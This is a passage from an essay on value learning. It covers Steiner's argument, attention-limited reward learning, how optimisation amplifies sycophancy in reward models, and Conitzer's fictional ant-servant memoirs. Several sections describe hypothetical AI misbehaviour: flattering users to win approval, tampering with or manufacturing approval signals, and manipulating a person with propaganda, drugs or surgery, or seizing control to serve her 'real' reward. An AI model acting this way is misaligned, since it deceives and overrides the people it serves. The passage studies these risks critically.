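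Steiner concludes that researchers shouldn't expect to extract a separate object called "human values" and plug it into a planner, which is roughly the aim of ambitious value learning. People care about how long things last and how they change, so a complete utility function would have to score entire histories of the world, and it would be far too large to build or use. A planner would instead have to keep consulting a more compact model of what people want. The planner and the model would become hard to separate if engineers trained them together. People also have opinions about how a machine should interpret their opinions, and taking those seriously could change any part of the machine. Steiner says the object that represents human values is therefore the whole machine.

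This argument rests on plausibility rather than experiments. It gives a convincing reason not to expect a complete list of everything people want, but many uses of value learning don't need one. A machine that helps the commuter reach her office by nine needs to learn only a small part of what she cares about, and roughly when to stop and ask.

A critic of Steiner's proposals raised a more general doubt. Every human brain encodes the world in its own way, yet visitors to a foreign country can learn what the locals value. Perhaps the problem is just one of generalising well from examples, which any very capable machine will have to do anyway. It could list all the reasonable generalisations of what people have told it, find cases where the generalisations conflict, and ask people about them. In the canteen example, the boss and temptation accounts differ on whether the woman would thank someone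 for hiding the cake, so the machine could ask her.

Asking helps, but only if the machine assumes that she usually means what she says. Her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and there is always a planner on which she says "yes, thank you" out of politeness. The assumption is much milder than rationality, and people make it about each other all the time. Steiner's reply to the critic concerns cases far from everyday life, where he thinks people give hasty and contradictory answers and two people who agree about everything ordinary may disagree completely.

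### Predicting the answer instead of the want

Under the proposal to ask people, whether a predictor treats them as agents or devices might not matter for value learning. A predictor that treats people as devices can still forecast what they would say. It could work out whether the commuter would approve of a plan, or what she would say about it after a month's thought, and choose the plan she would endorse. A perfect simulator would do this better than any human adviser could. It would need no $\theta$ and no artificial intentional stance, because the simulated commuter would supply the preferences.

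This reply is a serious one, because if the machine's forecasts are right and the questions are good, a person loses nothing when the machine classes her as a device. The reply leaves open whether her answers are a good enough guide to what she cares about when a powerful machine is searching for plans that produce the right answers.

Even honest answers reflect more than what people want. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models a person's choice between two responses as depending on the real difference in their value, how much attention the person can give to the comparison, and a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats. A nearly even split in votes may mean that the two responses are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that is hard to spot. Xing proves that, in general, no method can separate the three influences using choices alone.

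The usual formula can then rank answers wrongly even if most people pick the better answer in every pair. In an example similar to Xing's, answers A, B and C are really worth 2, 1 and 0. B's advantage over C is easy to see, but A's advantage over B and C is not.

| Comparison | Real difference | Attention | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B against C | 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% |
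| A against C | 2 | 0.05 | 52.5% |

With equal numbers of each comparison, the standard method gives A a score of about 0.07, B about 0.13 and the third answer about −0.20, so it ranks B first although A wins both its comparisons. Xing found a sign of the same problem in real votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. The votes contained cycles larger than chance would produce, and no method that gives each model a single score can reproduce them.

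A little information beyond the choices themselves may help. In a second dataset, where people judged what they saw, their response times carried information that single choices lacked about the size of the difference. Response times give only very limited access to the mechanism behind a choice, and they are useful here because the researcher already has a theory of what hesitation means.

Optimisation makes such errors worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward as a mixture

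$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

where $q$ is how acceptable an answer really is and $s$ is some feature that raters happen to reward. Training then multiplies the frequency of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales, with a smaller $\lambda$ meaning harder optimisation. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.7. An accurate answer with $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$ has a reward of 0.66. A flattering one with $q = 0.6$ and $s = 0.9$ has a reward of 0.69. If the two start out equally common and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the flattering answer ends up 1.35 times as frequent. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, it ends up 20 times as frequent.

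In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that reward models trained on large numbers of human judgments can pick up unintended biases, including sycophancy. Checking the raw judgments for a bias may not show what the reward model has learned. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a four-answer example where the judgments on balance favour one kind of answer, but the reward fitted to them favours the other.

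A more accurate predictor would remove some of these errors but not all. It would no longer predict that raters approve of flattery when they don't. But if raters do approve of flattery, a perfect predictor of their approval will identify the most effective flattery, including the false reassurance that would make the commuter press "approve".

It is also unclear what the machine has learned to predict. During training, what a woman thinks, what she types and what appears in a file on a computer normally agree, so a machine that tracks any of the three gets the same score. They can differ if someone changes the file, or if she isn't there to type anything. A machine that thought in quantum fields might have tied its forecasts to a pattern of charges in a memory chip, and its "approval" would then mean nothing once nobody was at the keyboard. One reply is to keep a person present to answer.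 Another is that machines which learn from human language have also read many descriptions of people who cheated, lied and tampered with records. In those descriptions, "she is satisfied" and "someone altered her answer" are different events, and a machine that matched language to the world could distinguish them, an advantage that Martians who worked from particles would lack.

The machine's plans may also change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can use propaganda, drugs or surgery. The table of everything a woman would do includes what she would do after such treatment. One account that fits the table is that she is fully rational throughout and the treatment gives her new wants. Another is that her wants stay the same and the treatment forces her to act against them. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 0.5 on both accounts. Treating her is worth 1 on the first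 account, because she would achieve her new wants perfectly, and 0.45 on the second, because she would achieve less of what she originally wanted. Treating her then has the higher expected value if the machine gives the first account a probability above about 9%.

If she makes mistakes, the machine could have a reason to take control even without that doubt, because by acting without error it could do better by her own supposed reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism doesn't capture ideas such as self-determination, which most people would want to invoke here.

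A defender of predicted answers can respond that the machine should consult the answer she would give if she were well informed, had time to think and hadn't been manipulated. These conditions are sensible, but a mechanistic model doesn't identify which conversations meet them. The simulator can run a million versions of her month of reflection, including some in which a persuasive friend changes her mind. Someone has to judge which of those friends informed her and which manipulated her. That judgement is a normative assumption like the one about her cake, though people may find it easier to agree on.

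### People as the better predictors

Humans already predict far better than some other creatures, such as ants. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* presents fictional memoirs of humans who serve ants, in a world where ants can direct humans. He takes alignment to mean that the humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, rather than what humans judge to be good for ants.

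In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They farm anteaters across much of the land, release them next to the ants and spear them at once, usually before they harm the ants. The ants cannot foresee this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm. A machine that produces approval by any means available would put people in a similar position.

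Other colonies are more cautious. In one memoir, the humans may take only actions that ants could recognise. When a fungus spreads, they can lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse. In another, the humans may do anything except alter what ants hold sacred. The ants never learn what a planet is, while the humans fill other planets with laboratories to protect anthills that must never change.

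The memoir closest to value learning has a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. The Council long ago gave up communicating with the ants about their preferences. It now interprets their behaviour to work out what they would want if they understood what humans understand. It has decided, controversially, that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has a meaningful answer, since ants that could understand it would have to be quite different from real ants. He says that if the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, this would reflect its own view of what is good for them more than anything the ants want.

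Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has a complete table of the woman's behaviour in the canteen, but too many ways of dividing it into wants and mistakes. The Council has a different problem. Even a complete table for every ant would contain no response to the offer of a spaceship, because nothing anyone could do to an ant would count as making the offer. Better prediction of ants would not supply that response. Humans who could redesign an ant's brain might create one that understood the offer, but they could presumably do so in many ways, and the redesigned ants might give different answers.

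Conitzer acknowledges that the comparison with ants has limits. Humans and ants both evolved, whereas people build AI. The gap between AI and people may also turn out smaller, so that a talented person could, with a lifetime of study, just about reach a machine's understanding of any one subject. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, though Conitzer sees no reason to be confident that humans can understand everything important. A machine might also surpass people in every intellectual respect and still have no access to what it is like to be human, in which case people could tell it something it couldn't work out alone.

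Language makes the largest difference for value learning. Unlike ants, people describe what they want and correct accounts of it every day. A predictor that needs to know whether the commuter would rather have a seat or arrive earlier can ask her, and she will understand the question. She would be in the ants' position only if she couldn't understand the options however patiently the machine explained them. A forecast of her answer would then show only what she would say without understanding the question.
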